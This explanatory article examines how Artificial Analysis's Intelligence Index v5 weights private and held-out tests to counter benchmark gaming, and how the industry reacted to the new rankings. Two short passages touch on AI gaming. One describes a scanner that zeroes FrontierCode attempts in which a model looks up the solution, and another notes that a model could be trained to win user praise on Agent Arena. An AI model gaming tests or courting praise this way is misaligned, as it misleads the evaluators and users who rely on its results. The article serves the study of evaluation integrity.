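# Benchmaxxing and the private tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index v5

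## The Intelligence Index and which of its tests are private

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ranks AI language models by a score from 0 to 100, based on their results on a set of tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models and sells its findings, has maintained the index since January 2024 and changes the tests several times a year. Version 5, released on 27 October 2026, was the first in which most of the score came from tests that developers cannot fully see. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the share at 60%, counting all "evaluations with private test sets or held-out answers". The company says it wants to prevent benchmaxxing, the field's term for developers gaming the tests.

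VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote in January 2026 that AI developers and enterprise buyers watch the index's rankings closely. In its report on the state of AI at the end of 2025, Artificial Analysis advertised benchmarking support and subscriptions, starting at $3,000 a quarter, to AI labs and other businesses, so some of the labs in the ranking are presumably also customers. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, used the ranking to argue that a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was unusually good for its size and price. Raschka (2026) keeps an online gallery of 110 model designs and shows each design's index score, where it has one, on its card. Raschka treats the score only as a broad check, because a gap between two models' scores could come from their training data, their reasoning settings or several other choices.

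The ranking covers proprietary models, which developers keep on their own or their partners' servers and offer only as a service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis distinguishes open-weight from open-source models because many downloadable models have licences too restrictive to count as open-source.

### From test results to one number

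A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. The index is a weighted average of a model's scores on nine benchmarks. It equals the sum of *w* × *s* across the benchmarks, where *s* is the model's score on a benchmark, from 0 to 100, and *w* is that benchmark's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Two of the nine tests illustrate how the index is calculated. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, has a weight of 15%, and HLE-Diamond, an exam in academic subjects, has a weight of 10%. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode and 68% on HLE-Diamond. FrontierCode therefore adds 0.15 × 46 = 6.9 points to the model's index score, and HLE-Diamond adds 0.10 × 68 = 6.8. The contributions are almost equal because FrontierCode's higher weight offsets the model's lower score on it. An index made of these two tests alone would give the model (6.9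 + 6.8) / 0.25 = 54.8, compared with its score of 58 on all nine.

AA-Briefcase, which sets models long office projects, produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task and also check each piece of work against a list of requirements. Artificial Analysis turns the results into the rating, which works as it does in chess: the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. To include the rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, which contributes 3.75 of the 15 points available, and each further 100 rating points add 0.75 points. The company freezes this converted score when it adds a model to the index, but the rating on its website can still change. Raschka gives this as one reason why recombining the published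 results may not reproduce the official total.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, makes up 15% of the index. Accuracy counts for 10%, and the other 5% depends on how rarely the model makes up an answer, so a model that declines to answer scores higher than one that gives a wrong answer.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and turn limits during a test. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and the physics test CritPt in its own open-source harness, Stirrup, and two Terminal-Bench tests in another, mini-swe-agent. A model gets up to 1,000 steps on a Terminal-Bench-Science task but at most 50 turns on a CritPt problem, and it scores zero on the CritPt problem if it runs out of turns before submitting an answer.

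All this makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but scored 51 on version 4.3 in September because the tests had become harder. Scores vary less within a version. For version 4.0, the company estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats with certain models. That interval reflects variation between runs of the same tests, not the quality of the tests or whether a developer had prepared for them.

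### The nine evaluations in version 5

Many benchmarks are public, so anyone can download the questions and often the answers. This creates a risk of contamination, which is when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, whether by accident or on purpose. Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, and a question that has been online for a year may well be among that text. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark in the index, dropped two tasks because their solutions were public.

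A private test set contains questions that the tester does not publish, so that developers cannot train on them. Held-out answers are solutions that the tester keeps secret, whether or not the questions are public. Under either arrangement, developers can still train on the test task, which means using training material that resembles a benchmark but does not include its questions.

The table gives the nine evaluations in v5, with the private ones first.

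| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Carry out linked tasks in long business projects | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source software | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or admit ignorance | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | Answers and choice of problems |
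| AutomationBench-AA | Complete office workflows across several apps | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out scientific research work in a terminal | 70 | 15% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do complex computer work in a terminal | 66 | 10% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% | No |
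| Total | | 5,156 | 100% | 60% of the weight |

Artificial Analysis did not itemise the 60%, but it equals the combined weight of five tests. The company marked four of them (AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience, CritPt and AutomationBench-AA) as private in its table for v4.3, and described the fifth, FrontierCode 2.0, as private in its v5 announcement. For each of the other four tests in the index, the company's methodology links to a public dataset or code repository.

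*AI Model Evaluations*, Artificial Analysis's catalogue of its tests, tags AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA as "Private Dataset", but not CritPt v2. If only the tagged tests counted as private, the private share of the index would be 50%, which is not a majority. The 60% figure depends on the wider definition in the announcement, which includes held-out answers.

The figure is also a share of weight. By number of tasks, the private share is larger, at 3,920 of 5,156, or 76%. AA-Omniscience accounts for 3,000 of those private tasks, all short questions. Without it, the private tests would hold 920 of 2,156 tasks, or 43%.

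The two ways of counting differ because individual tasks vary greatly in weight. One CritPt problem is worth 10/40 = 0.25 index points, while one AA-Omniscience question is worth 15/3,000 = 0.005, a fiftieth as much. If a developer obtained the answers to four CritPt problems that its model had always failed, the model would gain one index point. To gain a point from the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience, it would need 300 answers. Each leaked answer from a small, heavily weighted set would therefore inflate the index far more than one from a large set.

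### Four ways of keeping a test secret

Artificial Analysis developed AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience itself and controls their questions and answers. These two tests make up half of the private weight. AA-Briefcase has four scenarios, each a business problem that runs over several weeks, with two to five tasks a week. The model works offline from a pool of real and synthetic files, such as spreadsheets, Slack exports and interview transcripts. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample, AA-Briefcase-Lite, to show what the tasks look like.

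AA-Omniscience also has a public sample. The first version of the test had 6,000 questions, of which Artificial Analysis published 600. For v1.1, it removed those 600 from the scored set, along with questions that had become too easy, and released a new public set. It calibrated the new set so that models have about the same accuracy and hallucination rate on it as on the private questions.

FrontierCode belongs to Cognition, a partner of Artificial Analysis that makes AI coding tools. Cognition keeps the 132 tasks private, and Artificial Analysis runs them in Stirrup, so at least two companies have to keep them secret. Replacing the tasks would take a lot of work. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for the original FrontierCode based on software they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. Artificial Analysis lists no public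 sample for version 2.0.

Much of the material around a FrontierCode task is nevertheless public. The tasks concern real open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. In the previous version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task paired a project with a real issue, which is a request or bug report of the kind such projects usually post publicly. Artificial Analysis evidently takes seriously the possibility that a model will look up the solution, since a scanner checks the record of each attempt and the attempt scores zero if the scanner flags a lookup. The exact task, the tests and the grading criteria are private, but they may not be everything a model would need to know to pass.

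AutomationBench, which is partly public, comes from Zapier, a company that sells software for linking business apps. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* offers 600 public tasks for research and experimentation and bases its rankings on a separate, held-out set. Artificial Analysis uses 657 held-out tasks. In one example on the leaderboard, a sales deal has just closed. The model must mark the right record as won, email the executive team with the correct amount and customer tier, and alert the support team because the customer's parent account has an urgent case open. It must also avoid three wrong addresses, which it might pick from an outdated record, from a similar-looking account or by default. Zapier's official score is strict pass or fail. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each completed objective, but no credit for a task in which the model breaks a rule.

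With a held-out split, developers can learn much more about the private tasks than they could from a handful of samples, because they have hundreds of public tasks in the same format and the same six areas of business.

The physicists who wrote CritPt keep its solutions secret on a grading server. Artificial Analysis sends a model's answers there in batches and gets the marks back. Other labs and researchers can apply for access to the server, which is granted case by case. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added up the private share of v4.2, it counted the original CritPt's solutions as held-out data, but not its problems. For version 5, the company took the 70 problems of the revised CritPt, removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and keeps the list of the remaining 40 secret. Hiding the list is a modest protection, since anyone with the problems and a few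 strong models could probably guess much of it. The test's privacy depends mainly on the answers, and a developer who knew the problems could still pay physicists to solve them.

### How the private share grew

The private share more than tripled between June and October 2026.

| Version | Date | Private share | Private tests and their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1 | June 2026 | 18% | AA-Omniscience 12, CritPt 6 |
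| v4.2 | September 2026 | 40% | AA-Briefcase 15, AA-Omniscience 15, CritPt 10 |
| v4.3 | September 2026 | 45% | The same, plus AutomationBench-AA 5 |
| v5.0 | October 2026 | 60% | The same, plus FrontierCode 2.0 15 |

When Artificial Analysis released v4.2, it said the 40% was double the figure for v4.1, which implies 20%. The weights it published for v4.1 in June add up to 18% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the company probably rounded. Of the 42 percentage points that private tests gained by October, 35 came from the three new tests and 7 from giving more weight to AA-Omniscience and CritPt.

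The company had planned v5 as one large update but released parts of it early, in v4.2 and v4.3, because new models were arriving so quickly. Changes since v5.0 have been smaller. In November, v5.0.1 made CritPt's grading more robust. The index is now labelled v5.0.2, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* now points to a Terminal-Bench 4.1 with the same 66 tasks and updated checks.

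Over the same months, Artificial Analysis was removing public tests from the index, mostly because of saturation, which has little to do with secrecy. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Terminal-Bench applies a strict version of this to single tasks, counting a task as saturated when every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five.

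Artificial Analysis overhauled the index in January 2026 because of saturation. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles), which AI companies had often cited in their marketing. VentureBeat reported that the best models scored 50 or below on the new index, compared with 73 on the old one. In June, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. In September, it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, for the same reason. It had also replaced two older tests of AI agents in June, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, with newer, harder tests related to them.

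Privacy was clearly one reason AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking in v4.3. τ³-Banking is a public test in which models handle customer support for a bank. Artificial Analysis cited AutomationBench-AA's broader range of workflows, and also said that the changes in v4.2 and v4.3 added private test sets to prevent gaming.

The reasons for the last round of changes are less clear. Version 5 removed GDPval-AA (professional tasks from 44 occupations), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning across long documents), and the announcement doesn't explain why. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the index in June, at 20%, but the company had already halved that in September. Version 5 also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions that is just as public.

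The changes to the index only partly fit a move toward private tests. All three of the removed tests used public tasks. Removing them freed 25 points, and halving the weight of GDP.pdf freed another 5. Artificial Analysis gave 15 of those 30 points to FrontierCode and the other 15 to Terminal-Bench-Science, whose 70 tasks anyone can download.

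## Artificial Analysis's case for private tests

### What the company said

Artificial Analysis explained most plainly why it keeps tests private on 4 September 2026, when it released version 4.2 of the index with 40% of the weight on held-out material. It wrote that this "reduces the ability for labs to game evaluations" and promised a larger held-out share in version 5. The phrase "prevent gaming" appears four times in the announcement, but the company did not name any lab that had gamed a test or estimate how much gaming had raised scores.

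Artificial Analysis said less about its motives when it released version 5 on 27 October. It advertised at the top of its announcement that most of the index is private, but gave a reason for secrecy only for FrontierCode, whose tasks "stay private to avoid contamination". Contamination is a milder charge than gaming because it can happen by accident.

The word "benchmaxxing" came from the press and appears in neither announcement. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated, Dealing a Major Blow*, wrote for the technology site Gizmodo on 29 October that private questions and held-out answers both suggest an attempt to curb benchmaxxing. Pearl described the practice as feeding models old questions from online repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and datasets. Pearl inferred this motive without quoting the company in support, but the September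 announcement makes the inference reasonable.

杨 (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, likewise presented the share of private tests as a way to limit contamination and score-chasing, but wrote that version 5 had replaced most of its public questions with private ones. That overstates the change, since private tests already had 45% of the weight in version 4.3.

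The company's two founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, discussed the problem at more length in a January podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). They didn't use the word "benchmaxxing" there either. Asked about possible "shenanigans" by the labs, Hill-Smith said the biggest issue was the conceptual one that labs start to aim at whatever gets measured, and explicitly did not mean training on the test questions. Hill-Smith's example was competition mathematics, at which models had become exceptional. That kind of reasoning has some relevance to how people use coding agents, but a model that improves at competition mathematics clearly doesn't improve as much as a coding agent.

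Hill-Smith said there was "no silver bullet" for this apart from building new tests of the abilities that matter most to users. Secrecy came up only in connection with AA-Omniscience. The company had published just 10% of that test because short factual questions are especially easy to contaminate, since a model that has seen the answer can simply repeat it. The general remedy in January was therefore to keep replacing tests, but by September the company was recommending private tests to protect the whole index.

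### Where "benchmaxxing" comes from

Benchmaxxing means raising a model's benchmark scores by preparing it for the tests, without an equal gain in real usefulness. The suffix comes from internet slang such as "looksmaxxing", which means doing everything possible to improve one's appearance. O'Toole's *-maxxing* (2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records a definition that Andrew Lamb published on X on 4 August 2025. Lamb defined the verb as adding optimisations that affect only benchmark results and have little application in real use. The word was probably in use earlier, since people seldom define a word that nobody is using. Envisioning's glossary entry *Benchmaxxing* (2026) dates it to 2024, which is plausible but weaker evidence than a dated post.

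The argument for private tests depends on how benchmaxxing is defined. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Nick Heiner blamed benchmaxxing on incentives and poor methodology, and defined it as training too hard on benchmarks, in a way that departs from what people care about. Unlike Heiner's and Lamb's definitions, Pearl's requires the developer to have the questions. A private test set stops benchmaxxing in Pearl's sense almost by definition, but a lab could still do what Heiner described without seeing the questions.

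### Five ways to raise a score

shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, advises anyone who builds a benchmark to think of every way to maximise its score, because developers will eventually find the simplest ones. A public benchmark offers at least five. A private test that an outside company runs blocks some of them.

The crudest way to inflate a score is to include the questions and answers in the training data, whether on purpose or not, so that the model can recall answers instead of working them out. If a model would solve a share *p* of the questions without memorising, and it has memorised the answers to a random share *m*, its score will be *m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*. Memorising therefore adds *m* × (1 − *p*). With a tenth of the answers memorised, a model that would otherwise score 40% gains 6 points, while one that would score 90% gains only 1. Memorising thus inflates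 scores most on hard tests, which are what the index consists of. Keeping the questions private prevents this for as long as they stay secret.

Rewording is harder to catch, because a developer who searches training data for exact matches to known test questions will miss a paraphrase or translation that teaches the model the same answer. Reworded questions can also get into training data innocently, since people discuss benchmark questions on forums and in blog posts. Keeping the questions private prevents this because outsiders have no original to reword.

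A developer can write or buy thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark and train on those without any leak. Secrecy does not prevent this, and Artificial Analysis makes it somewhat easier because transparency is also one of its principles. For AA-Briefcase, the test built on long office projects, Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the model's instructions, the prompt for grading against the list of requirements, much of the software in the workspace and the names of the six AI models that act as judges. The harness is open source, and there are sample tasks to copy. A developer could build a fairly close imitation of AA-Briefcase and train on it without seeing any of the 91 real tasks.

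Whether that would be benchmaxxing depends on what the model learns. Practice on realistic office projects may well make a model better at them, which is the skill the test is meant to measure. Artificial Analysis sometimes relies on labs responding to its tests this way. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that one aim of AA-Omniscience was to change the labs' incentives. Most tests reward guessing on every question, but the original AA-Omniscience score deducted a point for each wrong answer, which gave labs a reason to train models to admit when they don't know.

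A developer can also tune a model to the test questions without training on them. The developer runs each new version on the public set, keeps the changes that raise the score and repeats, a process researchers call hill-climbing. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) wrote, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," but added that hill-climbing is still expensive.

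Some of the improvement from hill-climbing is real and some is luck. For example, a developer might have 20 versions of a model that would each solve half of a very large pool of questions. On a test of 100 questions from that pool, chance would typically move each score by about 5 percentage points in either direction (the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05). The best of 20 independent scores is, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score would be about 59%, and the developer might mistake it for progress. On new questions, that version would score about 50%. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

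A private test blocks this as long as developers can't take it repeatedly. Artificial Analysis tests some models before their public release, sometimes through a private connection that the lab provides. The protection would weaken if a lab could submit many candidate models and release only the one with the best score.

The fifth route is to choose favourable test conditions. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examined the results that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with their new models in one week of September. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Their figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 19.6% and 46.7%. Marie thinks the models alone are unlikely to explain gaps that large, and that different harnesses, tools, budgets, scoring rules or benchmark versions are more likely causes.

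In tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps, the harness can greatly affect the score. It controls the tools, the time limits, the retries and how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Marie cites SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points with no change to the model. A company launching a new model can search for the best configuration and then compare the result with older, third-party or lower-effort scores for its rivals. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the conditions were the same, but objects to a table that looks like a head-to-head experiment when nobody ran one.

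The protection here comes from having one outside tester run every model, which covers the public tests in the index as well. Keeping questions private makes no difference. This protection was also one of the company's original reasons for running tests itself. Hill-Smith recalled that Google had given 32 worked examples in every topic to Gemini 1.0 Ultra because it wanted a score that beat GPT-4's on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

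Artificial Analysis says it now tests all models under identical conditions, with some allowance for settings that the labs recommend. But reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem, can affect the score more than the choice of model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on version 5 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. The company lists these as separate results. Using the same harness for every model may also favor some models over others.

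An outside tester also has to worry about whether the model it receives is the one customers will get. Under what it calls its mystery shopper policy, Artificial Analysis opens accounts that don't use its own web domain and repeats its tests through them. According to Hill-Smith, no lab has objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't manipulate the results. The same concern probably helps explain why labs accept private tests, even though a lab may gain from inflating its own score.

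### What first place is worth

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, the day after version 5 appeared. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced it as the company's strongest model. Pearl pointed out that the second sentence of the announcement reported the model's first place on version 5, with a score of 59. Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results the same day, when only selected users had access to the model. Most readers of the announcement therefore had to rely on test results. The mystery shopper check presumably had to wait, since it depends on ordinary accounts.

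Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by one point, which could be due to chance if version 5 is about as noisy as Artificial Analysis estimated version 4.0 to be. But eight weeks earlier, at the start of September, Google's best model was tenth on the index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days but its flagship* (2026). Meta had just overtaken Google, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, taunted Google on X with "gemini who?"

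None of this is evidence that Google gamed the index. Carbon led four of the nine evaluations, two of which are private (AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA). The launch does show how quickly a company can turn a ranking into publicity.

The practice is widespread. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that developers used to establish what their models could do mainly in peer-reviewed papers, and now do so in press releases and blog posts that highlight selected benchmarks. Labs also hope a good result will improve their next funding round and share price, among other things, according to bdtechtalks in *AI benchmarks are confusing*.

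### The argument in full

Artificial Analysis has never set out its case step by step in its announcements. In its strongest form, it would run roughly as follows:

1. Developers profit from a high place in the ranking, so some of them will use whatever cheap means they have of raising their scores.
2. Published questions provide such means. Copying, rewording and repeated tuning can all raise a score without an equal gain in the ability that the test is supposed to measure.
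3. Developers do these things to different degrees, so the order of the models changes as well as the level of the scores.
4. Outsiders usually can't correct for this, because few developers disclose their training data.
5. Nobody can copy, reword or tune against questions they have never seen, and a single outside tester takes the choice of harness away from the developers.
6. Therefore, if two indexes have equally good tests and an outsider runs both, the one with more weight on private tests should rank the models more accurately.

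The argument can hold even if nobody cheats, because accidental contamination could replace the first premise, provided that it affects some models more than others. It can also hold even though private tests don't prevent training on similar tasks. But it depends on the second and third premises being true on a scale that matters, which has to be measured. It also depends heavily on the condition that the tests are equally good, since keeping a badly made test secret does not make it accurate.

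Private tests have 60% of the weight in version 5, which cuts what a developer can gain by inflating its public test results to about half of what it was in version 4.1. Suppose a developer found a way to add 10 points to its result on every public test in the index. Its index score would have risen by about 8 points in version 4.1, where public tests had about four-fifths of the weight, but would rise by 4 in version 5. That could still change the top of the ranking. At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 and GPT-6.1 Sol was third with 55, so 4 extra points would have put GPT-6.1 Sol first.

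### The company's other reasons

Artificial Analysis redesigned the index partly because of gaming, but it also wanted tests that the best models had not yet mastered and tasks closer to real work. Saturation has been a recurring problem. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that almost every new model would max out the first version of the index, which included exercises in writing short Python functions. Later versions were harder, covered more kinds of use and moved away from simple questions and answers.

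Artificial Analysis's 2026 announcements reflect the same aims. In September, the company added the private AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a public test from the data company Surge AI. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, with information spread across text, tables, charts and footnotes. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets all the criteria that experts wrote for that task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%. Although GDP.pdf was not secret, it was difficult and resembled work that people are paid to do.

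In the version 5 announcement, Artificial Analysis emphasized these aims more than secrecy. It described the index as measuring tasks that reflect "real-world usage today" and noted that all nine evaluations left significant room for progress. FrontierCode is private, but it also sets a more realistic standard than many coding tests because it measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's change. Terminal-Bench-Science, the other new test, is public, and the best model scored 63% on it.

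Some changes served more than one purpose. The revisions of AA-Omniscience and CritPt, for example, removed easy questions and also left less of each scored set public. Replacing an old test with a new one also gives some protection against gaming, even when the new test is public, because labs have had less time to train for it and its questions have had less time to spread across the web. Hill-Smith's remedy from January therefore offers some of the same protection as secrecy, although this protection fades as a test ages.

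## How the industry reacted

Most reactions to version 5 focused on one result rather than on Artificial Analysis's general case for private tests. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best proprietary one had grown from 3 points to 12. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Pearl reported that it fell from fourth place to ninth less than a week after its debut.

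### What people believed before version 5

The news was awkward for anyone who had used the old index to show that open models had nearly caught up, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) did in September. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open technology, wrote that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points at 60% of the price. It cited version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, in which closed models took the first four places and open models the next four. Mozilla also fitted a trend to the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind. That estimate doesn't depend on the Intelligence Index, so it could be right even if the old index was badly wrong.

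Much of the optimism dated from July, when Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3. 央视新闻's *全球媒体聚焦* (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's digest of a Business Insider article, collected praise from American technologists. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the model a major victory for the open-source community. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thought the countries and companies that led in open science might also reach the frontier first. Hugging Face runs the main site for downloading open models, so it benefits when they do well.

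Axios wrote that month in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones, and that the best American models might end up as expensive niche products.

佘 (2026) took K3.1 Pro's fourth place as a sign that "China is back". The commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, appeared on the Chinese portal ifeng on 26 October, the day before version 5 came out. It described two gloomy months in which Chinese developers had released only their faster, cheaper models. Critics had used the lull to argue that earlier Chinese successes came from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. 佘 answered that K3.1 Pro had improved even after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation.

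Distillation is a different accusation from benchmaxxing, since a distilled model may really be good at what it has learned. But the argument over distillation probably made some readers quicker to believe that benchmark scores overstated Chinese models' abilities.

佘 also repeated Artificial Analysis's forecast that the gap would shrink to 3 points once Moonshot released the model's weights. Moonshot had not released them when version 5 replaced the old index, so, as Pearl pointed out, the 3-point gap never technically existed.

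### Ramaswamy's question

Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the cloud data company Snowflake, posted the new results on X and asked whether open models had been catching up or the tests had been leaking. According to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on a Business Insider article, he reasoned that a company that knows exactly how others will test its model can train it to excel at those tasks, but the model may still do worse at real work.

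Snowflake makes money from proprietary models. Rework's *Snowflake Summit 26 Day 1 Just Collapsed the AI Stack Decision* (2026), an article on a software vendor's site, reported in June that Snowflake's platform carried both top model families. Ramaswamy shared the opening keynote of the company's conference with Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Snowflake can presumably sell proprietary models more easily if customers think open ones are far behind.

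Ramaswamy does not simply oppose open models, though. In forecasts for 2026 published by Fortune (2025), he expected wider access to competitive models and new standards for measuring AI reliability. Snowflake has also published a favourable result for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Snowflake gave GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the same 103 programming tasks, three times each. The code had to work on both Snowflake and another database system, DuckDB.

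With three attempts at each task, GLM solved 66% and Opus 67%. Opus was more consistent, solving 53.7% on the first attempt compared with GLM's 47.6%. GLM used almost twice as many tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but still cost far less.

Z.ai is unlikely to have trained on a test that Snowflake built around its own product, so a leak probably doesn't explain GLM's strong result. The test covered older models and one kind of programming, so its results are of little use for judging the rest of an index. But they are some evidence that an open model can compete on unfamiliar questions.

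There are also more possibilities than the two in the question. Open models could have been catching up while some tests leaked, and the gap could have widened without any leak if the new tests cover more of what open models do badly. Besides, the gap was 3 points on an index that was already 45% private.

### Lambert's concession

Nathan Lambert, who co-founded the large language model research company Trillium Labs, told Business Insider in early November that the old ranking had rated open-weight models too highly, VnExpress reported. Lambert's view deserves more weight because Lambert supports open models.

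That is a milder claim than saying the questions leaked. A ranking can overrate a model because its developer trained on the questions or because the tests favour what the model does well. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert had raised both problems in an April essay, which gave three reasons for not treating the index as a measure of the gap between open and closed models. The first two are that benchmarks change along with the uses people have for AI and that a model's rank can differ from its usefulness in practice. The third, and the only one that describes benchmaxxing, is that developers adjust their training to raise scores.

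Lambert's essay on version 5, published the day after the release, was more about how hard it is to make good tests. He wrote that people underestimate how difficult independent evaluation is.

### The press

Pearl called the effect on Kimi's ranking "devastating", but said that benchmaxxing was not the only possible explanation. It added that Artificial Analysis is a young private firm, not an academic institution or standards body. VnExpress concluded that the threat cheap Chinese models pose to OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices may have been exaggerated.

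In China, 杨 wrote that open models had not become worse overnight. The news site Implicator also noted that the results do not show that any model got worse. But 杨 also wrote that the new index had squeezed the "water" out of scores that developers had optimised with public questions. The figures in 杨's article fit this claim poorly, because HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, the two tests where 杨 found Kimi's deficit most glaring, are both public.

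杨 also reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 28% on the private test FrontierCode 2.0, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. That result would be surprising if open models had done well only because they had seen the questions.

Several of these articles treat "open-weight" and "Chinese" as nearly the same thing. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two labels suggest different explanations. Publishing a model's weights has no obvious bearing on whether its developer trained for the tests, whereas labs in one country might well share priorities, data suppliers or customers.

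### Explanations without cheating

The physicist Stephen Hsu explained the wider gap on X by saying that American models were ahead in mathematics and science and that the Chinese labs "have not prioritized this area at all". Pearl, who quoted the post, mentioned no commercial interest on Hsu's part. If Hsu is right, the wider gap is real and the old index partly hid it.

Hsu's evidence was a series of recent conversations with Chinese labs. Outsiders can't check those, and a lab may prefer to describe a weakness as a choice. But Moonshot's own account of K3.1 Pro fits what Hsu reported. *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (凤凰网 [ifeng], 2026) lists the areas that Moonshot set out to improve: programming, 3D design, financial research, factual accuracy and complex agent tasks. Mathematics and natural science are not among them. However, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena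 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the model's final training covered hundreds of fields, some of which may have been scientific.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the AI industry, had already made a similar but more general argument in August. They wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, and that it would be a mistake to judge all past models by a single set of benchmarks. On this view, the size of the gap depends partly on which tests are current, and it can change when an index replaces its tests, even if nobody has prepared for any of the tests. They also considered GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had increased Anthropic's revenue.

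### What the developers said

Moonshot does not appear to have responded to version 5. It released K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November, Beijing time. The Chinese reports of the release led with a different ranking, Agent Arena, where the model placed first among open-weight models and 13th overall. The report by ifeng.com (凤凰网) did not mention version 5.

As 问舟 explained, Agent Arena rates models using people's real sessions with AI agents rather than a fixed list of questions. Its operator, Arena, records whether users confirm a task is done, whether they praise or complain, how often they correct the model and how often its commands fail. It uses these signals to estimate how much better or worse each model does than the average. K3.1 Pro's rating, based on more than 17,500 long sessions, was +5.1%, compared with +0.9% for Kimi K3.

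A developer can't memorise the answers to a test like this, but it could train a model to earn praise. The components of the rating suggest that this difference matters. K3.1 Pro improved from +1.3% to +7.7% on the balance of praise and complaints, and from −4.5% to +7.9% on the reliability of its commands, but only from +3.8% to +3.9% on tasks that users confirmed as successful.

Thirteenth place on Agent Arena is also lower than K3.1 Pro's ninth place on version 5. The two rankings include different models, so the places are not strictly comparable, but the Agent Arena result gives little support to the claim that the new index was unfair to Kimi.

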